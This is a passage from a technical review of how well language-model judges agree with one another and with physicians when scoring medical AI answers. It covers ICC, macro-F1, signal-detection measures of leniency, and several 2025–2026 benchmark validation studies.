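Dinc and Ardic write that both judges scored Gemini and Llama at 63% or lower. This is wrong for Gemini. Claude gave Gemini 90%, 10 points out of 480 less than it gave its own answers. The judges agreed that GPT-4o's and Claude's answers were better than Gemini's and Llama's, but disagreed on the order within each pair.

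Judges can give similar totals and still disagree widely on individual criteria. The judges' totals for Llama differ by 31 points, but Claude gave Llama's answers 80 out of 80 for absence of factual errors and 0 out of 80 for reflection, while GPT-4o gave them 43 and 37. These two 37-point differences cancel out in the total.

The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) over all 160 answers was 0.153 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.295). The consistency ICC, calculated from the F statistic that Dinc and Ardic report, is about 0.16, so very little of the disagreement comes from one judge being uniformly stricter.

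The ICC for each of the four models ranged from −0.149 to 0.048. Dinc and Ardic attribute the negative values to scores that bunch near the top of the scale. This is sound in principle, because ICC falls when the answers hardly differ in quality. Suppose the raters' disagreement has a variance of 1. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 3 points, the ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If nearly all the answers deserve an 11 or a 12 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the ICC is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20, even though the raters disagree no more than before.

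This fits the answers by GPT-4o and Claude, to which both judges gave average scores between 10 and 11.4 out of 12, but not Llama's answers, which averaged 6.8 from Claude and 7.5 from GPT-4o and had the lowest ICC.

A more serious problem is that Dinc and Ardic did not keep the case-by-case scores that GPT-4o, as judge, gave to two of the four models, Llama and GPT-4o itself. They reconstructed these scores from the totals for each criterion. ICC depends on which cases earned the points, and totals don't contain that information. The two models with reconstructed scores are the two with negative ICCs, and they supply half of the data behind the pooled ICC of 0.153. That figure is therefore weak evidence, and the totals are a better guide to how far the judges differed.

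### Why the judges differed on Gemini's answers

Dinc and Ardic found that 15 of Gemini's answers dealt with the wrong case. After seeing the scores, they hypothesized that Claude gives partial credit for sound clinical reasoning even when it is about the wrong patient, while GPT-4o scores such answers close to zero. They leave this hypothesis for later studies to test and argue that neither approach is wrong in principle.

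The scores on individual criteria support only part of this. Claude gave Gemini's 40 answers 78 out of 80 points for agreement with guidelines. At most two answers lost a point, so at least 13 of the 15 wrong-case answers got full marks rather than partial credit. For fit to the patient's anatomy, Claude gave 79 out of 80. An answer about a different patient cannot deserve full marks on that criterion, so Claude either did not detect the mismatch or did not lower the score for it. GPT-4o's low scores on these answers follow the rubric more closely, but this conclusion depends on the separate finding that the answers dealt with the wrong case, which the two sets of scores could not have shown.

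The wrong-case answers also cannot explain the whole gap. Fifteen answers are worth at most 30 points on any one criterion, but the judges differed by 36 points on guidelines, 38 on anatomy, 33 on contraindications and 35 on factual errors. GPT-4o must have been stricter on some of Gemini's other answers too. The hypothesis doesn't fit Llama either, because GPT-4o gave its reasoning 70 out of 80 and Claude gave it 50. Dinc and Ardic attribute this to credit that GPT-4o gave for reasoning in wrong-case answers, the habit they otherwise ascribe to Claude.

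The judges agreed on one case with a checkable right answer. A patient with a brain aneurysm had suffered a brain hemorrhage three weeks earlier, which rules out the two blood-thinning drugs that one type of device requires, and both judges gave Llama 0 for missing this. They differed much more on reflection, where Claude gave its own answers 41 out of 80 and GPT-4o gave the same answers 75. Dinc and Ardic emphasize this criterion, but it comes from a framework for which they cite their own book, and Dinc works at the INVAMED Institute for Medical Innovation. Independent groups should therefore repeat the work before anyone relies on that emphasis.

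### Sixty judge designs on questions with known answers

The PsychiatryBench and endovascular studies used few judges, and neither reported how much changing the instructions affected a judge's scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured this with ten judge models, outside medicine. In their main test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. Each judge received the question, the answer and the correct solution, and decided whether the answer was right. Combining the ten models with three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 judge designs.

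All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the questions. On another 124, at least 90% of the designs agreed, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct. They decided the remaining 47 by hand. Measured against these verdicts, the designs were 92.7% to 98.3% accurate.

Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use "leniency" for the share of a judge's errors that are false passes (wrong answers marked as right). On the 124 near-unanimous questions, this share was 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The difference is smaller than these percentages suggest, because GPT-5.5 made only 5 errors in 744 verdicts on these questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash made 27.

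Based on the error counts over all 600 questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed about 5.6 percentage points too many answers and GPT-5.6 Terra about 0.8 points too few. The same answers would therefore score more than 6 points higher on average with Gemini 3.7 Flash than with GPT-5.6 Terra, although the two judges' accuracies are close, at 94.1% and 95.6%.

On near-unanimous questions, the majority verdict counts as the truth, so a judge that is right when the others are wrong is marked wrong. Each model accounts for 6 of the 60 designs. If all 6 disagree with the other 54, agreement is exactly 90%, which still counts as near-unanimous, and the dissenting model is marked wrong even if it is right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that their accuracy figures are weaker because the labels come partly from the judges.

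They also had the ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence. Here they varied the rating scale (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) instead of reasoning effort. The table gives the average effect of changing one design choice while keeping the others fixed.

| Design choice | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed, all questions | Verdicts that changed, 47 ambiguous questions | Shift in toxicity rating (1 to 7 scale) |
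|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.2 points | 4.1% | 36.5% | 0.15 |
| Prompt length | 0.4 points | 2.5% | 17.5% | 0.15 |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 13.5% | not tested |
| Scale | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.19 |

The model mattered most for the yes-or-no verdicts, and reasoning effort hardly mattered. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the main source of variation in both tasks, but on toxicity the scale had a larger average effect. Nearly all of that effect came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the middle of a range. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the effect fell to 0.07. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), which tested the scoring of clinical reasoning, also found that model size was a key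 factor in how closely a model's scores followed human ones.

No model was best across all twelve combinations of prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with the human toxicity ratings in four of them and ranked ninth out of ten in two others. A comparison of judges that uses one prompt and one scale may therefore favor a model that would rank near the bottom with a different prompt.

Judges differed more on toxicity than on sentiment, and so did the human raters, whose Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment. Judging free-text clinical answers is probably more like judging toxicity than like checking an exam answer against a known solution, so the 96.5% average accuracy should not be assumed to hold in medicine.

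### Whether finer criteria bring judges together

By contrast, three judges in MedRealMM, a medical benchmark, scored answers against detailed criteria, and their mean scores were within 3% of one another. One explanation is that narrow criteria leave judges less to interpret. Judges can apply different standards when they score "agreement with guidelines" from 0 to 2, but they have little room to do so when they check whether an answer "states that the patient cannot take two blood-thinning drugs". The agreement on the aneurysm case fits this explanation, although it is a single case.

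In the exam experiment, the longest prompt made the judges stricter but also moved them further apart. It added principles, step-by-step instructions and 14 worked examples, including the rule that one critical error makes a whole answer wrong. The error counts imply that, compared with the shortest prompt, it reduced false passes from about 330 to 250 in 12,000 verdicts but increased the number of right answers marked as wrong from about 75 to 225. The gap in pass rate between the most lenient and the strictest model grew from 5.4 points with the shortest prompt to nearly 8 with the longest, because some models applied the new rules much more strictly than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors rose from 23 to 76, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 76 to 63.

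The two results are compatible because longer instructions differ from finer criteria. However, yes-or-no questions are not enough to make judges agree. Afrasyab's judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and GPT-5.5 still accepted many more of the same replies than Grok 4.3 did.

Close averages are also a weak form of agreement, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Two judges that each mark 70% of criteria as met could give opposite verdicts on as many as 60% of them, if they mark entirely different criteria as unmet. The 3% therefore means that the three judges were about equally lenient on average, but they may not have passed the same answers.

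A direct test would be to have the same judges score the same answers twice, once against broad criteria and once against those criteria split into single checkable statements. If finer criteria increase agreement, the judges' average scores and individual verdicts should both be closer in the second round.

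## Judges checked against physicians on yes-or-no criteria

Some of the largest collections of physicians' verdicts concern yes-or-no criteria. A judge can err by marking a criterion as met when physicians say the answer fails it, or as not met when they say the answer satisfies it. Judges differ a great deal in how their errors divide between these two types, and an overall agreement figure does not show this.

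### HealthBench's check of GPT-4.1

In 2025 OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader by calculating the macro-F1 of its verdicts against the physicians'. OpenAI scored each physician the same way against the others who had marked the same item, usually only one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. As Borgohain and Mariathas argue, this means it agrees with physicians about as well as a second physician does.

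The check covers only the 34 shared criteria, so it does not show how well GPT-4.1 applies the many thousands that were each written for a single conversation. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage over any later rival. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors that medical rubrics miss, points out that HealthBench attributed differences between graders to prompts and a benchmark tuned to GPT-4.1.

Macro-F1 may also not distinguish between judges. The Inspect Evals developers, who adapted *HealthBench* for the Inspect testing software, ran the check on three small models (GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and found no significant difference. They kept GPT-4o mini as the default judge, although they consider it outdated.

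### Five judges on 6,853 physician-marked items

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, split the agreement figure into its two parts. MAM-AI is a question-answering assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android phone. To choose a judge for its answers, Ren ran HealthBench's grading procedure with five models on the same 6,853 items, 77% of which physicians had marked as met.

The percentages below cover only the items on which the physicians agreed with one another. The last three columns are calculated from Ren's two rates, and the next subsection explains d′ and c.

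| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria marked "met" | Unmet criteria marked "not met" | Average of the two rates | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70.5% | 1.65 | −0.96 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74.1% | 1.60 | −0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76.0% | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75.1% | 1.38 | −0.18 |
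| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76.0% | 1.44 | +0.19 |
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | – | – |

Answering "met" for every criterion would agree with the physicians 85.2% of the time, more often than three of the five judges do. Among the five, the more unmet criteria a judge catches, the lower its agreement with the physicians. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest agreement, yet it marks as met more than half of the criteria that physicians agree are unmet. gpt-5 catches the most unmet criteria but has the lowest agreement, because it also marks 30% of the met criteria as unmet, and there are nearly six times as many met criteria as unmet ones.

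An agreement figure is hard to interpret without the share of criteria that were met. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4-mini judge matched trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items, all for answers by one model, GLM-5. That is excellent if 60% of the items were met, but if 95% were met, a judge that always answers "met" would do about as well.

The average of the two rates, often called balanced accuracy, removes the advantage of guessing the common label, so a judge that always answers "met" scores 50%. Four of the five judges score between 74% and 76%, and Llama-4 Maverick is clearly lower. If physicians agreed on about three quarters of the items, as they did in HealthBench as a whole, the "not met" column is based on roughly 780 items and each average has a standard error of nearly one point. The differences among the top four could therefore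 be largely chance.

### Separating discrimination from strictness

Balanced accuracy still depends partly on where a judge draws the line between "met" and "not met". Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates the placement of that line from the judge's ability to tell met criteria from unmet ones. It assumes that each item provides some amount of evidence that the criterion is met, and that the judge answers "met" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. The evidence varies from item to item and forms two overlapping bell curves, one for criteria that are met and one for those that are not.

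The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). It measures discrimination. A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the judge is guessing. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is called c. A negative c means a lenient judge and a positive c a strict one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the formulas:

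d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of met criteria that the judge marks "met", and F is the share of unmet criteria that it marks "met". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For gpt-oss-120b, H is 0.840 and F is 1 − 0.679 = 0.321. The z values are 0.99 and −0.46, so d′ is 1.46 and c is −0.26.

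Across the five judges, d′ runs from 1.38 to 1.65, a range of 0.27, while c runs from −0.96 to +0.19, a range of 1.15. The judges therefore differ much more in how readily they mark a criterion as met than in how well they distinguish met from unmet criteria. Under the same assumptions, these d′ values correspond to an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.88.

If every judge's threshold sat at the midpoint, Llama-4 Maverick would move from the worst balanced accuracy to the best. It would classify about 80% of both kinds of criteria correctly, compared with 75% to 79% for the other four judges. But an evaluator can't move the threshold of a judge that returns only "met" or "not met", because items with the same verdict can't be told apart afterwards. The evaluator would need a graded output from the judge, such as a probability, or would have to change the prompt and test it again.

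These formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a variant for unequal widths, in which the evidence varies more when the signal is present. If the curve for met criteria were 1.25 times as wide as the other, the equivalent of d′ would run from 1.39 for gpt-5 to 1.85 for Llama-4 Maverick. If it were narrower by the same factor, the values would lie between 1.33 and 1.47, and gpt-5 would rank first. One pair of rates per judge cannot show which case holds, so the ranking of the five judges by discrimination is uncertain. The wider spread in strictness appears under all three assumptions. Confidence ratings from the judges would resolve the ranking, because they allow an AUC that makes no assumption about the curves.

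Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it is an open model, so anyone can rerun it and reproduce its scores. It also had the closest met-rate of the five to the physicians' 77%, at 3.8 points lower over all items. The largest open models were too lenient, and gpt-5 was nearly 19 points too strict, so paying for a stronger judge would have made calibration worse.

On the items where physicians agreed, Nemotron-253B has the highest macro-F1, at about 0.75 compared with 0.70 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.64 for gpt-5. Macro-F1 favours judges that mark about as many criteria as met as the physicians do, and Nemotron is the best calibrated on these items. The published rates imply that it marked 86% as met, compared with 85% for the physicians and 76% for gpt-oss-120b. The choice of judge depends on which errors the evaluator wants to avoid. For a benchmark that must expose bad answers, gpt-oss-120b is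 more useful because it catches 68% of unmet criteria, compared with 55% for Nemotron.

Ren's validation also leaves out two tasks the judge is later used for. MAM-AI's evaluation uses the same judge to count key facts in answers to Kenyan clinical cases and to grade the answers' safety on four levels, and neither task is a HealthBench criterion.

### An offset that changes with the type of criterion

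Ren reasons that a judge's bias cancels out when the same judge scores both systems in a comparison. It does if the bias is equally large for both systems, which depends on what the judge is lenient or strict about. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) found in *MeditronFO* that this bias varies with the type of criterion.

Their project trains medical language models whose data and code are fully public, and uses Google's Gemma-4-31B as the HealthBench judge in place of GPT-4.1. To compare the two judges, they needed a model with scores from both, and the only one was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They regenerated its answers, scored them with Gemma-4-31B and a second open judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores for the same reasoning setting. HealthBench's Hard subset consists of 1,000 difficult conversations, and its Consensus subset scores 3,671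 conversations on only the 34 shared criteria.

| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (published by OpenAI) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma-4-31B scored the model 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on Hard and 6.4 points lower on Consensus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation and stricter on criteria shared across conversations. A constant correction can't remove these differences. Subtracting 6.9 points from every Gemma score would match GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark, but leave Hard 4.7 points above GPT-4.1's score and Consensus 13.3 points below it.

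GPT-4.1 and the two open judges graded different answers, because OpenAI's figures come from its own run of gpt-oss-120b. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to the judges because their run at low reasoning effort scored higher than OpenAI's at high effort on both the full benchmark and Hard. Gemma and Qwen can be compared directly because they graded identical answers. Qwen gave scores that were higher than Gemma's by 9.4 points on the full benchmark, 15.8 on Hard and 5.9 on Consensus, so the gap between these two also depends on the subset.

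Inspect Evals shows a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini as the judge, which graded 250 conversations per subset. Compared with the results in OpenAI's paper, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5 to 19 points higher on Hard and 10 to 12 points lower on Consensus. On the full benchmark, the differences were at most about 5 points and went in both directions. An evaluator who compared only the full-benchmark scores would probably conclude that GPT-4o mini is a fair substitute for GPT-4.1.

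Against HealthBench's physician verdicts, Gemma-4-31B reached a macro-F1 of 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705). Physicians reached 0.672 by the same method, so Gemma did slightly better than a second physician would. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about 0.01 higher than Gemma. Two judges with such similar macro-F1 can still produce scores that differ by 6 points on the criteria this check covers and by 12 on HealthBench Hard.

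HealthBench has no physician verdicts on criteria specific to one conversation, so it cannot show whether GPT-4.1 or Gemma is closer to physicians on them. GPT-4.1 is the reference only because OpenAI used it first. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a small Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, does include such verdicts. Two physicians marked 911 conversation-specific criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51.

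One finding in *When Rubrics Fail* seems to conflict with this. Each pair of its three graders agreed much more often on question-specific criteria than on shared ones. Score differences can still be larger on Hard if the disagreements there run in one direction, because they then add up in the average instead of cancelling out.

### Training a judge on physicians' verdicts

*ClinConsensus* tested three judges against two groups of physicians. Each group had marked eleven models' answers to 250 cases on 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, giving 82,500 verdicts per group. The judges were GPT-5.1, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and a version of Qwen3-8B that the team trained further on about 52,000 physician verdicts. The table gives each judge's macro-F1 against each group.

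| Judge | Physician group 1 | Physician group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physician verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

Agreement between the two physician groups averaged 0.772 across the eleven models. By this measure, GPT-5.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B are about as good as a second group of physicians, and the trained judge is better.

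GPT-5.1 was too strict. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, against 51.0% for physician group 1 and 54.3% for group 2. At that rate, its macro-F1 against group 1 could not exceed about 0.86, even if every criterion it marked as met was right. Its met-rate and macro-F1 imply that it passed about 65% of the criteria that group 1 marked as met and rejected about 92% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.5. Against group 2, d′ is about 1.6. If the untrained Qwen3-8B marked about as many criteria as met as the physicians did, its macro-F1 of 0.782 corresponds to a d′ of only about 1.6 against group 1. GPT-5.1 may therefore discriminate better than Qwen3-8B, despite its lower macro-F1.

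*ClinConsensus* still uses GPT-5.1 as its main judge. The model had not been given the physicians' verdicts, and the paper treats its strictness as a way to keep scores conservative. This is harder to defend for the headline score, which gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. That threshold is based on 285 answers written by physicians, which met 10.19 criteria on average. Other physicians marked those answers, but GPT-5.1 marks the models' answers. GPT-5.1 is 14 points stricter than physicians, or about 4 criteria in 30, so an answer that physicians would credit with 13 criteria might get 9 and score zero. In the main results, 2,608 of 27,500 answers got no credit because they met only 8 or 9 criteria. Many of them would probably have passed with a judge as lenient as the physicians.

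Strictness changed the rankings less than the scores. Across all 2,500 cases, GPT-5.1 marked a smaller share of criteria as met than the trained judge did for every one of the eleven models, by 8.7 points on average. Both judges ranked GPT-5.2 first, and they shared two of their top three models and four of their top five. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.79. Kendall's was 0.64, which means the judges ranked about 10 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite order. Lowering every model's score by the same amount would not have changed the order, so GPT-5.1 was stricter with some models' answers than with others'.

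Rankings were more stable in *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models that used three HealthBench graders. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores, followed by Llama 3.3 70B and then gpt-oss-120b, though all three ranked the released models in the same order. However, two versions of Qwen3-4B swapped places under gpt-oss-120b in a comparison of candidate base models. Rankings are most likely to stay the same under a different judge when the gaps between systems are larger than the differences between judges.

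The team trained the judge on physicians' verdicts for answers from 12 models and tested it on answers from 11 others. But the physicians marked answers from 23 models in total, all to the same 250 cases, so the training and test answers appear to share their cases and criteria. The judge could therefore have learned how physicians apply each particular criterion. That is useful for a fixed benchmark that will score new models, but it makes the gain from training weaker evidence about new criteria or about the full benchmark's 2,250 other cases.

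The trained judge also agreed more with each physician group than the groups agreed with each other, probably because learning from many physicians' verdicts averages out their individual errors.

### A narrow task with detailed rules

The judge that agrees most closely with physicians answers a much narrower question. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, built it at the Mayo Clinic to monitor a virtual assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently sorted 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients into four classes, based on whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary.

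The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same steps as the physicians. It decided whether the question was in scope, then whether the answer was sound or the refusal appropriate, and these two decisions determined the class. Its prompt included approved clinical guidance, worked examples, and rules for borderline topics such as wound drains, insurance and emergency symptoms. Collaco and colleagues refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions from two physicians, then used it unchanged on the real exchanges.

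The judge chose the same class as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. When the four classes are reduced to "correct" and "incorrect", it identified 94.6% of the correct responses and 90.2% of the incorrect ones. Always answering "correct" would have matched the physicians 72.2% of the time. The judge's rates on correct and incorrect responses give a d′ of about 2.9, roughly twice that of MAM-AI's judges, with a threshold near the midpoint.

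This is probably partly because the physicians and the judge used the same definitions, the guidance was in the prompt, the reference was a verdict the physicians had agreed on, and the questions covered only one kind of care. HealthBench's shared criteria apply to conversations about any medical topic, and its verdicts come from physicians who did not discuss their disagreements.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the assistant and the judge, so an error in its medical knowledge could produce a wrong answer and lead the judge to accept it. The judge had its own library of approved guidance, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats all exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed more than 11 on average.

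The judge failed 50 responses that physicians had accepted and passed 35 that they had rejected. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 and found that the judge objected to half of them as too general for the question, for example about timing or technique, and to 10 for sending the patient to emergency services without addressing the concern. They describe the judge as requiring more detail than the physicians did.

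They did not review the 35 in the same way, although these matter more for safety. Of these, 23 were answers to questions within the remit, which the judge classed as good but physicians had judged wrong, incomplete or inappropriate. A hospital that used the judge to decide which exchanges physicians should read would not have sent them any of the 35, about one in ten of the assistant's faulty responses.

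## Judges checked against physician panels on graded scores

Many medical evaluations use graded scales, such as 1 to 5 for the quality of a diagnosis, instead of yes-or-no criteria. On these scales a judge can be off by one point or by several. Four studies from 2026 compared judge models with physicians on graded scales. They covered difficult published cases, South African hospital patients, questions from Rwandan health workers and simulated emergency triage.

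### Eight judges on five clinical tasks

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gathered physicians' scores from seven earlier studies into a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. It contains 9,217 scores by 11 physicians. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Eight judge models then scored answers to five tasks with only the published rubrics to guide them:

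- **NEJM case conferences:** lists of possible diagnoses for hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Bond scale runs from 0 to 5, and 5 means that the list includes the correct diagnosis.
- **Landmark cases:** diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric, with credit for evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps.
- **Grey Matters cases:** management decisions, with a separate rubric for each question.
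- **NEJM Healer:** consultation notes on a 10-point rubric.
- **Emergency cases:** diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, also on the Bond scale.

A judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score differed from theirs by at most 1 point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other scales. The table gives this agreement for the three proprietary judges, with weighted kappa in brackets.

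| Task | Physicians with one another | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM case conferences | 92% (0.68) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 87% (0.65) |
| Landmark cases | 67% (0.92) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 30% (0.54) |
| Grey Matters cases | 95% (0.90) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 71% (0.86) |
| NEJM Healer | 77% (0.83) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 75% (0.58) |
| Emergency cases | 88% (0.66) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 87% (0.72) |

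No judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. Claude matched them on NEJM Healer and the emergency cases, Gemini on the Landmark cases and NEJM Healer, and GPT-5 on none. The five smaller open models were generally further from the physicians, but two of them, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with physicians on 87% of the NEJM conference answers, the same as GPT-5.

The judges look a little worse by weighted kappa. The best judge exceeded the physicians' kappa only on the emergency cases. On the Landmark cases, Gemini's agreement equals the physicians', but its kappa is 0.80 against their 0.92. The comparison also slightly favours the judges, because Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' consensus or average score, which is steadier than the individual scores they used to compare physicians with one another.

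The one-point tolerance is generous on the Bond scale. Physicians gave the conference answers 88% of the maximum on average, so most of their scores must have been high. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with every physician score of 3, 4 or 5, but would never identify a wrong diagnosis.

The largest differences between judges also come from very few patient cases. The 185 Landmark answers in the test concern only four cases, because Buckley and colleagues held back two for training, and the Grey Matters answers concern three. The published confidence intervals treat each answer, or each set of answers to one case, as independent, so they understate how much the results could change with different cases.

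### Leniency that changes with the task

Claude was the strictest of the three proprietary judges on the NEJM conferences, where its scores averaged 71% of the maximum against the physicians' 88%. On the emergency cases it was the most lenient, with 82% against the physicians' 78%. Both tasks use the Bond scale, so the rubric cannot explain the change. Adding 17 points to Claude's scores would match the physicians' average on the conferences but exceed it by 21 points on the emergency cases.

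Some of this change may come from the physicians. Buckley and colleagues found that a judge trained on the physicians' scores for the conference cases gave full marks to a borderline answer, and they suggest those physicians may have been lenient. The other two judges were also inconsistent. Gemini matched the physicians' average of 74% on the Landmark cases but scored 11 points below them on the conferences and 5 points above them on NEJM Healer. GPT-5 came closest to the physicians on the conferences, at 80%, but scored 15 points below them on the Landmark cases.

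These shifts explain much of the poor agreement on the Landmark cases. On a 19-point rubric, the 10% tolerance is 1.9 points. Claude averaged about 3.2 points below the physicians and GPT-5 about 2.9, so either judge would fall outside the tolerance on most answers even if it ranked them exactly as the physicians did.

It is possible to estimate how well they ordered the answers. If the judge and the physicians have the same standard deviation, s, and their averages differ by d, then:

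correlation = weighted kappa × (1 + d² / 2s²)

With a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is about 0.64 for Claude and 0.68 for GPT-5. With 3 points, about the smallest value consistent with the physicians' own agreement and kappa, the correlations are 0.76 and 0.78. Gemini's is 0.80 in both cases because its average matched the physicians'. Gemini is probably still the best of the three on this task, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the 68% and 28% figures.

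Gemma-3-12B is a more extreme example. On the Grey Matters cases, it agreed with physicians on only 17% of answers but had a kappa of 0.60. Buckley and colleagues calculated kappa on individual questions and agreement on the total for each case. A consistent shift would produce this pattern, because small errors in the same direction on every question add up in the total.

### Strict scores in roughly the right order

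Judges can also be strict on every quality they score. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 as judges on cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two internal medicine physicians or two paediatricians reviewed 300 cases and agreed on their own diagnoses. They then scored a language model's diagnosis for each case, and the treating doctors' diagnosis for 30 of them. They rated the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety, each from 1 to 5.

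The judges used the same scales as the panel and received its diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer, but did not see the patient's full record. A second set of panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses with the same limited information as the judges.

All three judges were stricter than the first panels on all four qualities, by 0.66 to 1.3 points on average. They rarely gave a 5. They matched the first panels' exact score in 20% to 32% of cases, while the second panels did so in 30% to 37%. The table shows the results for the main diagnosis. Its column for the error without the shift is calculated from the two columns before it.

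| Scores compared with the first panels' | Average shift | Typical error | Typical error without the shift | Spearman | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 lower | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 lower | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.72 lower | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Second panels | 0.40 lower | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference in scores. Its square is the squared average difference plus the variance of the differences. The judges and the second panels had similar total errors, but for different reasons. Nearly half of Opus's squared error came from being a point too strict on average, which shifting all its scores by a constant can correct. Almost all of the second panels' squared error came from scoring some diagnoses higher than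 the first panels and others lower, which a constant shift can't correct.

Rank correlation ignores the shift in scores, so it can be high even when exact agreement is poor. The judges' Spearman correlations with the first panels were 0.64 to 0.65 for the main diagnosis and 0.45 to 0.50 for safety, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for the second panels. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a companion paper, concludes that the three judges' combined scores align with the expert panels better than a second human panel does.

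This conclusion depends on the 30 diagnoses that the second panels scored. The 95% interval for the second panels' correlation on the main diagnosis runs from about 0.07 to 0.67, which includes the judges' values. Rouillard and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from those 30 diagnoses to compare the judges' average score with the second panels. The judges' average had the higher rank correlation in 76% of samples for the main diagnosis and 99.7% for reasoning. The judges therefore seem to have kept the first panels' order at least as well as the second panels did, and the evidence that they did better is strongest for reasoning.

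Rouillard and colleagues chose 54% of the cases because every AI model's diagnosis had scored poorly when judge models compared it with the treating doctors' diagnosis, so disputed cases are more common in the sample than on the wards. It is unclear how the judges would compare with panels on routine cases.

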